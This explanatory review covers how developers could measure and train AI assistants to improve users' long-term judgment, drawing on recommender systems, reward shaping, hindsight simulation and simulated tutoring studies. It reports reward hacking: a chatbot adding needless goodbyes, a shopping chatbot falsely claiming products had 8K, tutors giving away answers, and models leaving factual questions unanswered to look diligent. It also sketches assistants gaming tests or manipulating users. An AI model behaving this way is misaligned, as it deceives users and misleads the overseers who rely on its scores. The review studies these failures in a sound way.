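In the model, a learner's current skill and share of delegated tasks determine everything that happens afterwards, as long as the AI stays the same, so these two measures together may be a better proxy. Developers could estimate skill by occasionally giving users a task to do alone, and the share of delegated tasks from how often users hand tasks over.

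These two measures would still not be enough to compare versions of an assistant, because users keep using their version after the early measurement. Two people with equal skill and reliance today could still diverge if only one of them has a version that explains its answers. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* offers a method for estimating the long-term effects of changes that persist in this way. The method outperformed existing ones in two experiments on WeChat, a Chinese social network, each with more than a million users.

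### What recommender systems learned

Companies that recommend videos, music and posts have the most experience with proxies. An early example is *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which looked for behaviour that predicted whether occasional users of a very large platform would become frequent ones. Only 2.3% of two million occasional users did so within five months, which is too rare to tie to single recommendations.

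The researchers trained a model on four weeks of behaviour. Given one user who didn't later become frequent and one who did, it ranked the one who did higher 69% of the time. Among users with similar levels of activity, the figure was between 57% and 63%, so part of the model's accuracy came from how active people already were. The most consistent predictors were the variety of topics a user watched or read and how soon they returned to the homepage.

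The researchers then rewarded the recommender for increasing each of these. In live experiments, people visited more often, and the improvement from rewarding variety grew over time. This result depended on the definition of variety. People who became frequent users covered more topics in total but fewer topics per item, so variety measured per item would have been associated with fewer visits.

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a Spotify method for recommending new podcasts that people will still be playing over the following 60 days. The method treats early data as an incomplete view of the final outcome. Its model starts from the records of older shows and revises its forecast for each new show as daily listening figures arrive. It also tracks how uncertain each forecast is, so the system continues to try shows that might turn out well. In an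 experiment on the live service, this method did better than one without the early figures, and Spotify now uses the idea in its main recommender.

This kind of method suits listening because the final outcome is the sum of what people do each day, and Spotify records all of it. There is no similar daily record of people's judgment unless someone keeps testing them.

The most recent overview, *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging about proxies than the theory might suggest. It reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that a change that helps in the short run rarely does harm in the long run. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) analyses 200 experiments at Netflix, in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the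 decision after two months 95% of the time. It concludes that the benefit of running more tests can outweigh the loss of reliability.

However, the exceptions include changes to content quality, which is the closest equivalent to the quality of an assistant's advice. Facebook switched off several quality filters, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's by three months. Sigerson and colleagues also point out that platforms usually stop clearly bad experiments early, so nobody learns what their long-term effects would have been.

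All of these platforms wanted people to come back, but returning is a poor sign of good judgment. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the learner who has lost all skill uses the AI for every task, so a proxy that predicted visits perfectly would give that learner the highest score.

The methods carry over better than the measures do. Participants said that an elaborate index often does no better than the simplest proxy, an early measurement of the outcome itself. For judgment, that proxy would be the same kind of unaided test, given after a week instead of three months. The developer would still need to know how much of an early effect lasts, which varies. Contractor and Reyes's students kept most of their advantage for a week, whereas the drop in accuracy that Rani and colleagues measured right after chatbot use was much smaller after two weeks without the chatbot.

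Sigerson and colleagues also warn against reusing a proxy to evaluate a different kind of change. One participant imagined a company that learns from past experiments that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 goes up for a reason unrelated to activity on day 60.

### Hearts and farewells

Meta used a proxy of this kind to train a language model. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) took their signal from ordinary users of the Meta AI chatbot, who could press and hold a reply to give it a heart, or "Love" reaction. They chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to retention, defined as using the chatbot again 8 to 14 days after the first day. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the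 user came back were 8% higher, which would raise a 50% chance of returning to about 52%. The link was slightly weaker for thumbs-up clicks.

These figures come from comparing users, with adjustments for factors such as how many messages they sent, so they don't show that getting someone to press a heart makes them more likely to return. Cheerful people may both give more hearts and return more often.

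Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would receive a heart. It worked very well as an evaluation signal. Across ten versions of the chatbot's model, none of which Meta had trained directly for hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. This validates the reward model as a predictor of hearts, but not of retention, which they say is much harder to model.

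They then used the same score in training, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Users had often given a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The model with the most weight on hearts started saying goodbye to users who hadn't finished talking. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times and got a goodbye each time. Both models trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

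Researchers call this reward hacking. The model raises its score by exploiting a feature that accompanies good results but doesn't produce them. In the older conversations, a farewell usually followed a good exchange. After training made farewells common elsewhere, they no longer indicated a good exchange, so comparability failed. More proxies would help only if a needless goodbye affected them differently.

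The live test compared how often users reacted with hearts, so it doesn't show whether the new models kept more users. Han and colleagues suspect that the farewells could please people briefly but reduce longer-term use. They also found that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, which makes hearts an especially weak proxy for users' judgment.

### Scores taken from transcripts

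Developers could avoid users' reactions altogether and have a model grade the assistant's replies for behaviour that ought to help people think. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, built a public test of this kind. It covers six behaviours:

- asking clarifying questions
- not steering users away from their own values
- correcting misinformation
- leaving important decisions to the user
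- encouraging learning
- keeping social boundaries, for example by declining to act as a user's partner.

For each behaviour, a language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users. The assistant being tested replies once to each message, and another model scores the reply out of ten, deducting points for listed faults. In one test, a statistics student asks for help understanding why a measure of fit keeps falling, but doesn't want a direct explanation. A reply that asked what the measure was for and suggested a small experiment scored ten, while one that explained the answer outright scored zero. Across 25 models, average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for respecting users' values.

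To check the grading, Sturgeon and colleagues compared the main grader with three other models and with 468 people, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The main grader's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. This supports the claim that the grader applies the rules about as most people would. The study includes no real users whose later judgment could show whether following the rules helps anyone.

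Some of the rules may be poor proxies for reasoning. In the learning tests, the imaginary user usually asks not to be told the answer, so an assistant can do well just by following instructions. The tests don't show what it would do for the many students who just want the solution. In the tests on values, users care strongly about something odd, such as palindromes, and an assistant loses points for steering them towards conventional benefits such as money. This rule may protect users' freedom to choose, but asking whether they had thought their choice through might do more for their judgment.

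Sturgeon and colleagues describe the test as a diagnostic tool and say that developers shouldn't optimise for its scores. They call for randomised trials of the behaviours it measures. Sharma and colleagues didn't check their grades of disempowerment potential against later outcomes either.

Two of the longitudinal studies come closer to validating a transcript measure. Contractor and Reyes linked lasting gains to a collaborative style of use identified from chat logs, but such logs may be better evidence about the student than about the assistant. Rani and colleagues linked guiding questions from the assistant to better judgment later, but their evidence is only suggestive.

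To validate a score such as HumanAgencyBench's, researchers would have to randomly assign users to assistants that differ on it and test everyone's unaided judgment months later. One such trial could show whether a higher-scoring assistant left people better off. Learning how much weight each behaviour deserves would take more trials. Sigerson and colleagues explain that estimating an index from experiments alone requires at least as many long experiments as the index has components, so six behaviours would require at least six trials, each with a different mix of the behaviours. A developer would have to repeat some of them as assistants changed, but could use the index to screen new versions in between.

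## Turning a late outcome into a reward

Even with a valid measure of later judgment, a developer who wants to train on it must work out which replies deserve credit. If a user receives 300 replies over three months and then takes one test of unaided judgment, the developer has a single score to divide among all of them. Most probably made no difference, a few may have helped, and some may have done damage that later replies repaired.

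Anderson and colleagues see this credit assignment problem as one reason assistants drift towards pleasing people. Feedback becomes sparser and noisier as the delay grows, so training relies on whatever signal is plentiful, such as engagement.

### One score for 300 replies

Reinforcement learning usually discounts rewards that come late. With a discount of 0.99 per reply, a reply that comes k replies before the last one has a weight of

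0.99^k.

The last reply before the test has a weight of 1, the reply 69 before it has a weight of 0.5, and the first of the 300 has a weight of about 0.05. The final 100 replies have two thirds of the total weight. Suppose the score rose because, in the first week, the assistant taught the user to ask whether a medical trial had a control group. Training would still mostly reinforce what the assistant wrote in the last month.

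A developer can weaken the discount or remove it. A discount of 0.999 leaves the first reply with 74% of the full weight, and with no discount all 300 replies get the same credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes equal credit as a crude approximation that works on shorter tasks. In tasks with dozens of steps, each correct step after an early mistake gets as much blame as the mistake itself.

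These errors average out with enough users, but the number needed can be very large. Suppose scores on the judgment test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and putting a guiding question in every reply raises the average score by one point over the three months. A developer would need about 3,100 users, half with the questions and half without, to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect.

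In reinforcement learning, though, the model usually varies its behavior from one reply to the next. If each reply has a 50% chance of containing a guiding question, about 95% of users will get between 133 and 167 of them, so users barely differ in how many they get. If every question helps equally, the developer needs 300 times as many users, about 940,000, to detect the same effect. Those users are needed to learn about just one feature of the replies, and training adjusts a great many features at once.

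### Forecasting the score along the way

One remedy is a value model, which reads a user's record up to some point and forecasts the eventual test score. Developers would fit it to the records of people who had already taken the test, and then apply it after every reply to a new user. Each change in the forecast becomes a reward for the latest reply. Here is an example with only three replies:

| Moment | Score | Change, used as a reward |
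|---|---|---|
| Before the first reply | 60 (forecast) | – |
| After reply 1 | 60 (forecast) | 0 |
| After reply 2 | 64 (forecast) | +4 |
| After reply 3 | 61 (forecast) | −3 |
| Test | 66 (actual) | +5 |

The rewards add up to 6, the difference between the actual score and the first forecast. The assistant cannot change the first forecast, so maximising the sum of these rewards also maximises the test score.

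In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) developed this idea into a general method for spreading a late reward over earlier steps. They prove that this doesn't change which behaviour is best, as long as the total reward for each sequence of steps stays the same. This holds even if the forecast is poor, though a good forecast makes learning much faster. They also prove that a standard method, which passes information about rewards back one step at a time, needs exponentially more updates as the delay grows. RUDDER learned far faster on artificial tasks with delayed rewards, and it improved scores in Atari video games, most clearly in games with late rewards.

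Arjona-Medina and colleagues illustrate the method with someone who repairs and sells watches and wants to know whether a certain brand is worth repairing. Delivery costs arrive later and depend partly on the weather. A model that has learned how weather affects deliveries can subtract that effect and leave only the costs due to the brand. Similarly, a value model could learn that people score lower when they take the test late at night, and not attribute those lower scores to the assistant.

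The +5 in the last row exists only because the user took the test. If a developer stops testing people and rewards the assistant using forecasts alone, the proof no longer applies. Training would then maximise the forecast and might favour replies that raise it without helping anyone, much as Meta's chatbot learned to add needless goodbyes.

A value model also assigns credit when it detects a change, which may be long after the change happened. If the 40th reply teaches a user to check sources, but the user first does so after the 55th, the forecast may not rise until then. The 55th reply then gets the reward, unless the model has learned from other users that replies like the 40th tend to help. The forecasts can also reflect correlations that aren't causal, for instance if anxious people both ask for more reassurance and do worse on the test. Zhang therefore treats such forecasts as proxies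 until someone checks them against experiments that vary the reply.

Spotify's podcast recommender also revises a forecast of a two-month outcome as data arrive. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how much this method can lose while it is learning, and the limit depends on how much the early data reveal about the final result. But the recommender's task is easier because the system can measure how much people listen to each podcast and so knows which recommendation to credit, whereas a test score doesn't show which reply raised it.

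### Adding hints without changing the goal

Before developers have enough test results to fit a value model, they may still have a rough idea of what progress looks like. For instance, they may believe that users who ask for evidence are on the right track. Potential-based reward shaping lets them reward such progress without changing what the assistant ultimately aims for. Let Φ(s) be the developer's estimate of how promising a situation s is. When a reply moves the user from situation s to situation s′, the developer adds

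γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward, where γ is the discount. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that these additions leave the best behaviour unchanged, because they cancel out. Without a discount, the additions over three replies are

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) = Φ₃ − Φ₀.

When the record ends, the developer sets the potential to zero, which adds a final −Φ₃. The total is then −Φ₀, whatever the assistant did in between. As *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out, the estimate doesn't have to be correct, and developers can revise it during training. If Φ is the value model's forecast and there is no discount, shaping gives the rewards in the table, including the +5 at the end, which is the real score of 66 minus the last forecast of 61.

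The subtraction prevents a well-known failure. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. An assistant rewarded for every gain in understanding could similarly earn reward by repeatedly confusing users and then clearing up the confusion. With potential-based shaping, it would lose as much reward for the confusion as it gained for the explanation.

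A simple bonus lacks this protection. According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), bonuses at every step can favour longer sequences or delay the end of a task. If a developer gave a fixed bonus for each guiding question, the assistant might keep asking them after the user had understood.

The condition about the end of the record causes trouble when users skip the test. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states that any potential remaining at the end must not depend on what the system did. If a user leaves and the developer sets the potential to zero, the assistant gets the same total as if that user had scored zero. If the developer instead replaces the missing score with the last forecast, the assistant benefits when users leave while their forecast is high. Any other rule for missing scores would also affect what the assistant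 learns.

Bahrpeyma also notes that there is much less theory on whether shaping makes learning easier than on whether it preserves the goal. A good potential may reduce the number of test results a developer needs, but it can't replace them.

### Comparing whole records

Developers can avoid dividing credit by comparing complete records. In a common version of this method, a model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the better attempts more likely. If four attempts score 50, 60, 70 and 80, the average is 65, so every word in the best attempt gets a credit of +15 and every word in the worst gets −15. (The algorithm usually rescales these numbers.)

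With real people, the four records would come from four different users. Subtracting each person's score on an earlier test would remove some of the differences between them, but not the effects of everything else that happened to them after that test.

Zhang writes that to know the effect of one reply, a developer would have to restore the exact situation before it, substitute a different reply, and let everything afterwards follow the same rules. This is possible with a saved program but not with a person, because the transcript records only part of the person's state of mind.

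Zhang proves that with such hidden information, even the direction of an effect can be impossible to determine from logs. For example, suppose an assistant has a setting that makes it challenge its user. Half the users switch it on, half leave it off, their transcripts are otherwise alike, and everyone passes the later test. If those who switched it on would have failed without it, and the others would have passed either way, then challenging everyone instead of no one would raise the pass rate from 50% to 100%. If instead those who left it off would have failed with it, and the others would have passed either way, the same change would lower the pass rate from 100% to 50%. The logs are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them wouldn't help.

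Random assignment solves this problem, but only with large numbers of people. The alternative is to simulate the user, because a developer can restart a simulation as often as needed. For example, *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole attempt with noisier comparisons of single steps. Its method had higher average success rates than the other methods tested in simulated household and shopping tasks.

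### Rating a reply after its consequences

The best-developed use of simulation is as a substitute for the real consequences of advice. A rater who judges a reply right after reading it has to guess what will follow, and the reply itself influences that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead use hindsight feedback in *RLHS* ("reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation"), where raters see the reply's simulated consequences before judging it. A language model generates these consequences because waiting for real ones would be slow and could harm people.

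Their main example is an online shop with a chatbot. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution and can choose between three models. Only the chatbot has the specifications. In one case, none of the three had 8K, but a chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways of valuing such a conversation. Let U(s) be how well things turn out for the customer if the facts are s. Then

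foresight value = average of U(s) over what the customer believes

hindsight value = average of U(s) over what a separate world model predicts.

The customer's beliefs come partly from the chatbot, so the chatbot can increase the foresight value by raising false hopes. False hopes don't increase the hindsight value, because the world model predicts the facts without taking the conversation as input.

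In the shop, a purchase that lacks the required feature scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable television scores 1. A customer who believes the false claim expects 1 but gets −1, while one who hears the truth buys nothing and gets 0. Customers therefore rate the false claim higher than the truth immediately, but lower in hindsight.

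The reward can still discourage false claims when the world model is imperfect. Suppose the world model is wrong about the resolution 20% of the time. A customer who believed the false claim would then see an outcome worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6 on average, which is worse than 0. The false claim would average above 0 only if the world model were wrong more than half the time, and the chatbot can't raise that error rate by lying.

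Liang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as chatbots for shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated the outcomes. For each comparison, the simulated customer talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy, and chose the shop with the better service. In the hindsight condition, it learned how the purchases had turned out before choosing between the shops. The researchers collected 11,000 such comparisons for each kind of advice.

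In the shopping task, Llama-2-7B trained by reinforcement learning on immediate ratings earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customers' true benefit was −0.71. When it was trained with hindsight, the true benefit was 0.18. The benefit was still 0.12 when Llama-2-7B itself simulated the outcomes, so even a weak world model removed most of the harm.

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who each spent about five minutes on one shopping scenario. Participants asked a chatbot about the products, chose whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, rated the service again, and decided whether to keep the product.

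| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Per-turn approval failed here because people liked the two chatbots about equally, although one left them much worse off (first row). This mismatch between approval and later results also supports the first premise of the case for later measurement. But the results concern purchases in an imaginary shop, and participants learned the outcome within minutes.

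Liang and colleagues also tested whether the simulated customer made the same choices as people. In all ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people, it preferred the same shop as the human majority. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a simulator that matched the majority in only 80% of scenarios would still match it in all ten about one time in nine.

A hindsight reward depends on what the rater gets to see. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended one for $950 and said it was the only suitable option, although another suitable one cost $770. During training, simulated customers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, but not what the other products were like. Training therefore discouraged false claims about the purchase but did little to discourage leaving out a better option.

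Liang and colleagues prove that the possible error from ignoring later consequences shrinks exponentially as the simulated period gets longer, at a rate that depends on the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, stopping after 90 days could still miss up to 40% of the largest possible difference between two assistants, and stopping after a year could miss about 3%. This assumes that the simulation is accurate for the days it covers.

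The larger obstacle to training on users' reasoning is that the method relies on the facts being independent of the conversation. A chatbot can't change a television's resolution by describing it, so the world model can ignore the conversation. But a good conversation should change a user's judgment three months later, so a simulator of that judgment needs the conversation as input. The assistant could then influence the simulated outcome through its wording, and training might favour replies that improve the simulated judgment but not the user's. The argument that the method removes the incentive to raise false hopes doesn't cover this case.

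Hindsight simulation could still help with part of the problem. Suppose a simulated user reads an assistant's advice on a health claim, decides whether to believe the claim, and then learns whether it was true. The truth of the claim doesn't depend on the conversation, so this would reward assistants whose users end up with true beliefs. It wouldn't reward improving users' unaided judgment, because an assistant could earn the full reward by giving the right answer every time.

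### Tutors trained on simulated students

Education researchers have gone further and simulated the learner. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics tutor to write messages that lead to a correct answer in the student's next turn. At each point in a dialogue, they collected possible messages from human tutors and three language models. A model of the student estimated the chance of a correct answer after each message, and GPT-4o graded the message against a list of teaching principles. The researchers weighted the two scores equally and trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer messages with the higher combined score.

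The student model predicted that the trained tutor's messages had a 65% chance of leading to a correct answer, compared with 49% for GPT-4o's and 45% for human tutors'. The trained tutor followed the teaching principles about as well as GPT-4o did.

However, the same student model had supplied the training signal, so these results mainly show that the training worked as intended. That model was only moderately accurate, giving a correct student turn a higher probability than an incorrect one 76% of the time. The test dialogues also came from a dataset in which GPT-3.5 had played the students, and Scarlatos and colleagues call the lack of real students their most significant limitation.

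The reward also extends only one turn ahead. A tutor can make the next answer more likely to be correct by asking an easier question. The teaching principles should discourage this to some extent, but someone had to choose them in advance, and the study didn't test whether they help people learn.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, rewarded the whole dialogue instead. Their tutor was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, played the student. For each of 10,000 mathematics problems, they simulated eight complete dialogues of up to 16 turns. After each one, the simulated student tried the problem several times. Other models judged whether the tutor had been helpful and had avoided giving away the answer. The reward was

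share of correct attempts − λ if any judge rejected the dialogue,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The training compared the eight dialogues with each other and gave every tutor message in a dialogue the same credit, without a discount. The table shows how much more often the simulated student solved a problem after the dialogue than before it.

| Tutor | Gain in correct attempts | Dialogues that gave away the answer |
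|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give away the answer, which was the easiest way to improve the student's results. Larger penalties mostly prevented this, but only because the researchers had anticipated the problem and told the judges to look for it.

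Giving away the answer worked so well because the simulated student could still see the whole dialogue when it tried the problem again, unlike a person who takes a test a week later. Without the dialogue, the simulated student would do exactly as well on a new problem as it would have before the tutoring, because its parameters never changed. So this kind of student can't show a lasting gain or loss, whatever the tutor does.

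Researchers also use simulated students because training requires so many dialogues. One pass through the problems takes 80,000, and with real people each would be a tutoring session followed by a test.

The wider literature has the same gap. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examines 88 studies of tutoring with language models. Of these, 77 evaluated teaching quality in some way, but only 34 measured an outcome for the learner or the task, and there was even less evidence on delayed retention. The paper describes a trade-off in which frequent rewards are easier to train on but also easier to exploit, while late outcomes reflect real learning more closely but are noisier and depend more on the simulator.

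### Learning to drive with help

One method that aims at unaided skill has been tested with people. In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that share control of a vehicle with a learner. Ordinary systems correct the learner's steering, which can leave learners unsure how much they contributed to a good lap. The new method guides learners towards situations where they seem likely to learn the most.

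Srivastava and colleagues estimate how much a learner could gain from a situation as

learnability = expected result with help − expected result without help.

The idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued that people learn best from tasks they can manage with help but not yet alone. If help makes no difference, the situation is probably too easy or too hard. The system considers several routes and picks the one with the highest sum of average learnability and expected performance, weighted equally. It also reduces its help where learnability is high, so learners experience the results of their own actions.

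The researchers tested this on 60 people, mostly university students, in driving simulators. Half learned to race and half to park. In each task, ten people used the new method, ten used ordinary shared control, and ten practised alone. Everyone drove without help before and after the practice.

In racing, the new method improved unaided lap times about five times as much as ordinary shared control did, and its learners had fewer than half as many collisions during practice as those who practised alone. Practising alone improved lap times significantly more than the new method did, but it did less for smooth control and similarity to an expert's driving. In parking, the new method helped most clearly when learners started from an angle they hadn't practised, where they improved more than seven times as much as with ordinary shared control. Ratios like these can be large simply because the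 comparison group hardly improved, and with ten people in a group, one or two unusual learners can have a big effect.

The self-practice result is a reason for caution about simulated learners. Srivastava and colleagues had first tested their method on programs learning to land a spacecraft in a video game, where programs trained with the method performed better unaided than those that practised alone. The tasks differ, so this isn't a direct test of the simulation, but a developer relying on the simulation would have expected self-practice to do worse than it did.

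The method optimises learnability rather than optimising later skill directly, and the final drives only tested whether this had worked. In the human experiments, the researchers estimated learnability beforehand from other novices and kept it fixed. Sessions lasted about an hour, with no test on a later day, and Srivastava and colleagues call for longer studies of retention.

They suggest that the same approach could work for AI help with programming, where an assistant could offer a single line or a whole function. The learnability formula would need to change first, because a language model can solve many problems that are far beyond its user, and the gap between results with and without help would be largest on those problems. For example, an assistant could write a compiler for someone who has just learned what a loop is, but that person would gain little from watching.

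To estimate learnability, the system has to measure how people perform without help, and this part of the method carries over well.

### What a simulated user would have to get right

Simulated people often differ from real ones in ways that matter for training. *StudentSim* (2026) describes research in which simulated students differed systematically from real ones in how often they solved problems and what kinds of mistakes they made. Teachers who have worked with simulated students find them too attentive, too sophisticated in their language, emotionally flat and inconsistent from one turn to the next. An assistant trained on such users would get little practice with people who are bored, annoyed or only half reading.

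Researchers can make simulated students sound more realistic by training them on real dialogues. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) describes training a model to predict what a real student wrote next. But a model can predict ordinary conversations well and still respond wrongly to a style of teaching that rarely appears in them. *StudentSim* uses separate scores for how closely a simulator matches a particular student's records and whether it gives the corrected answer after guidance. Even the second score doesn't show whether the real student would have responded the same way. Finding out would take controlled studies with real students.

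For months of change in a person's reasoning, a simulator would have to reproduce at least the following:

- Learning and forgetting: what a user learned or stopped practising must affect later answers even when the old conversations are out of view.
- Choices about use: some people ask for hints, some ask for finished answers, and some leave if the assistant annoys them.
- Hidden differences: two users who write the same message may need different replies.
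- Life outside the chat: people also learn from their jobs, their friends and the news.

Developers could test whether a simulator reproduces the results of randomised studies of real people. Simulated medical students should keep making the AI's errors after its advice stops, as the students in Vicente and colleagues' study did. Simulated undergraduates should keep about three quarters of their advantage after a week, as those in Contractor and Reyes's study did. Three weeks with a sycophantic assistant should leave simulated users' intellectual humility almost unchanged. A language model's training data may include descriptions of these studies, so a fair test would need unpublished results.

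A simulator also has to predict the effects of replies that no earlier assistant would have written, because training pushes the assistant towards new behaviour that scores well. Passing tests on old assistants is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and developers would have to keep checking the simulator against new trials as the assistant changed.

### Crediting settings instead of replies

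Developers can greatly reduce the problem by applying the late outcome to fewer decisions. Suppose an assistant has a setting for how often it asks users to attempt a problem before it helps. A developer could randomly assign users to different levels for three months, test their unaided judgment, and move the default towards the level with the best results. Each user keeps one level throughout, so the developer doesn't have to divide credit among 300 replies. In the earlier example, this reduces the number of users needed to compare two levels from about 940,000 to 3,100.

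A deployment has already used a small set of decisions in this way, although with a faster signal. Adak and colleagues describe a study by Chung and others in which high-school students used a language-model tutor while a system trained by reinforcement learning chose the order of their practice problems, adapting the difficulty to signals from their interactions. After five months, students with the adaptive order did better on a final exam taken without help than students with a fixed order. This comes closest to the months-long change in real people that the proposal needs. However, the exam measured knowledge of a school subject, and the system took its signals from the practice sessions, not the exam.

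If a developer had to wait three months for each outcome, they could adjust a setting only about four times a year, and the best level for one version of the assistant might not be the best for the next.

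## How optimisation could spoil the measure

Even a setting that a developer adjusts only four times a year can end up tuned to the test instead of to users' judgment. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That is too sweeping, since school exams are targets and can still be useful measures. Measures fail in different ways, and some withstand much more optimisation than others.

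### Four ways to spoil a test of judgment

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

The mildest is regressional. Test scores are partly luck, so a developer who picks the version with the best score also picks the one with the best luck. If true gains and errors both follow a bell curve, then

expected true gain = measured gain × V / (V + E),

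where V is the variance of the true gains across versions and E is the variance of the errors. If the two are equal, a version that measures two points better than average is probably about one point better. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect "cannot be avoided", but it does limited damage, because a higher score still means a better assistant on average.

That reassurance depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with very large true gains, higher scores go with worse results among the top scores. A test marked out of 100 limits the size of any error, but a reward model trained to predict test scores usually doesn't.

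Extremal failures occur when optimisation pushes an assistant beyond the range in which anyone has checked the measure. In the fraction experiments, people who asked for hints did better alone than people who asked for answers, so an assistant trained on unaided scores might learn to give fewer answers. That could be good for users in moderation. But suppose someone asks what a letter from the tax office means, the assistant replies only with questions and suggested reading, and the person misses a deadline. Three months later they may well read official letters better and score higher on the test, but the score won't reflect the missed deadline.

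A similar habit has already appeared in training. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained two small models against a reward model that could not check facts but rewarded displays of diligence. The share of ordinary factual questions left unanswered rose from 10% to 67% for one model and from 21% to 98% for the other. Instead of answering, the models typically explained how to look the answer up.

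In the causal variant, someone changes the measure without changing what it used to indicate. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills, which makes the scores less informative about everything else. An assistant could teach such skills even with no information about the test, because training reinforces whatever tends to precede a high score. For example, if a news test always contains as many true headlines as false ones, a user who has noticed this can get the last few right by counting.

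An assistant could also improve scores by coaching people to hedge. The overconfident person in the earlier example could improve their Brier score from 0.28 to 0.25 by answering "50%" to everything, without gaining any knowledge. An honest 60% would score only slightly better and is harder to teach, since the assistant would have to know how often this user is right. Answering "50%" would worsen the score of someone who claims 80% and gets 80% right, from 0.16 to 0.25. Training on this score would therefore reward an assistant for giving the advice only to overconfident people.

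An assistant can also change who takes the test. If it annoys weaker users so much that they leave, the average score rises, just as attrition can skew the results of a study. Testing everyone who started using the assistant would prevent this, but those who left have little reason to take the test.

Adversarial failures involve someone whose goals differ from those of the people who set the measure. A product team whose bonuses depend on the score might invite mainly enthusiastic users to the test, and users who are paid for correct answers might ask a second assistant for help. The assistant could also raise its score by manipulating what users believe or want.

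### Training against a flawed reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic experiments on how far developers can optimise against a measure. Because human ratings are expensive, Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its comparisons. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and used the large one to check whether the replies had really improved.

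They measured optimisation by drift, the same quantity that standard RLHF penalises. Its technical name is KL divergence and its unit is the nat. A reply that has become 2.7 times as likely contributes one nat, and drift is the average contribution over the replies that the new model writes. With d as the square root of drift, two formulas fitted the results:

true score when picking the best of n replies = d(α − βd)

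true score in reinforcement learning = d(α − β log d).

Here α sets how fast the replies improve at first, and β sets how fast flaws in the reward model erode that improvement. Larger reward models had a smaller β. In both cases the true score rises and then falls, while the score being optimised keeps rising. The second formula implies that the true score returns to its starting point at 2.7 times the value of d where it peaked. In these runs d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so training for nearly three times as long as it took to reach the peak would erase the entire gain.

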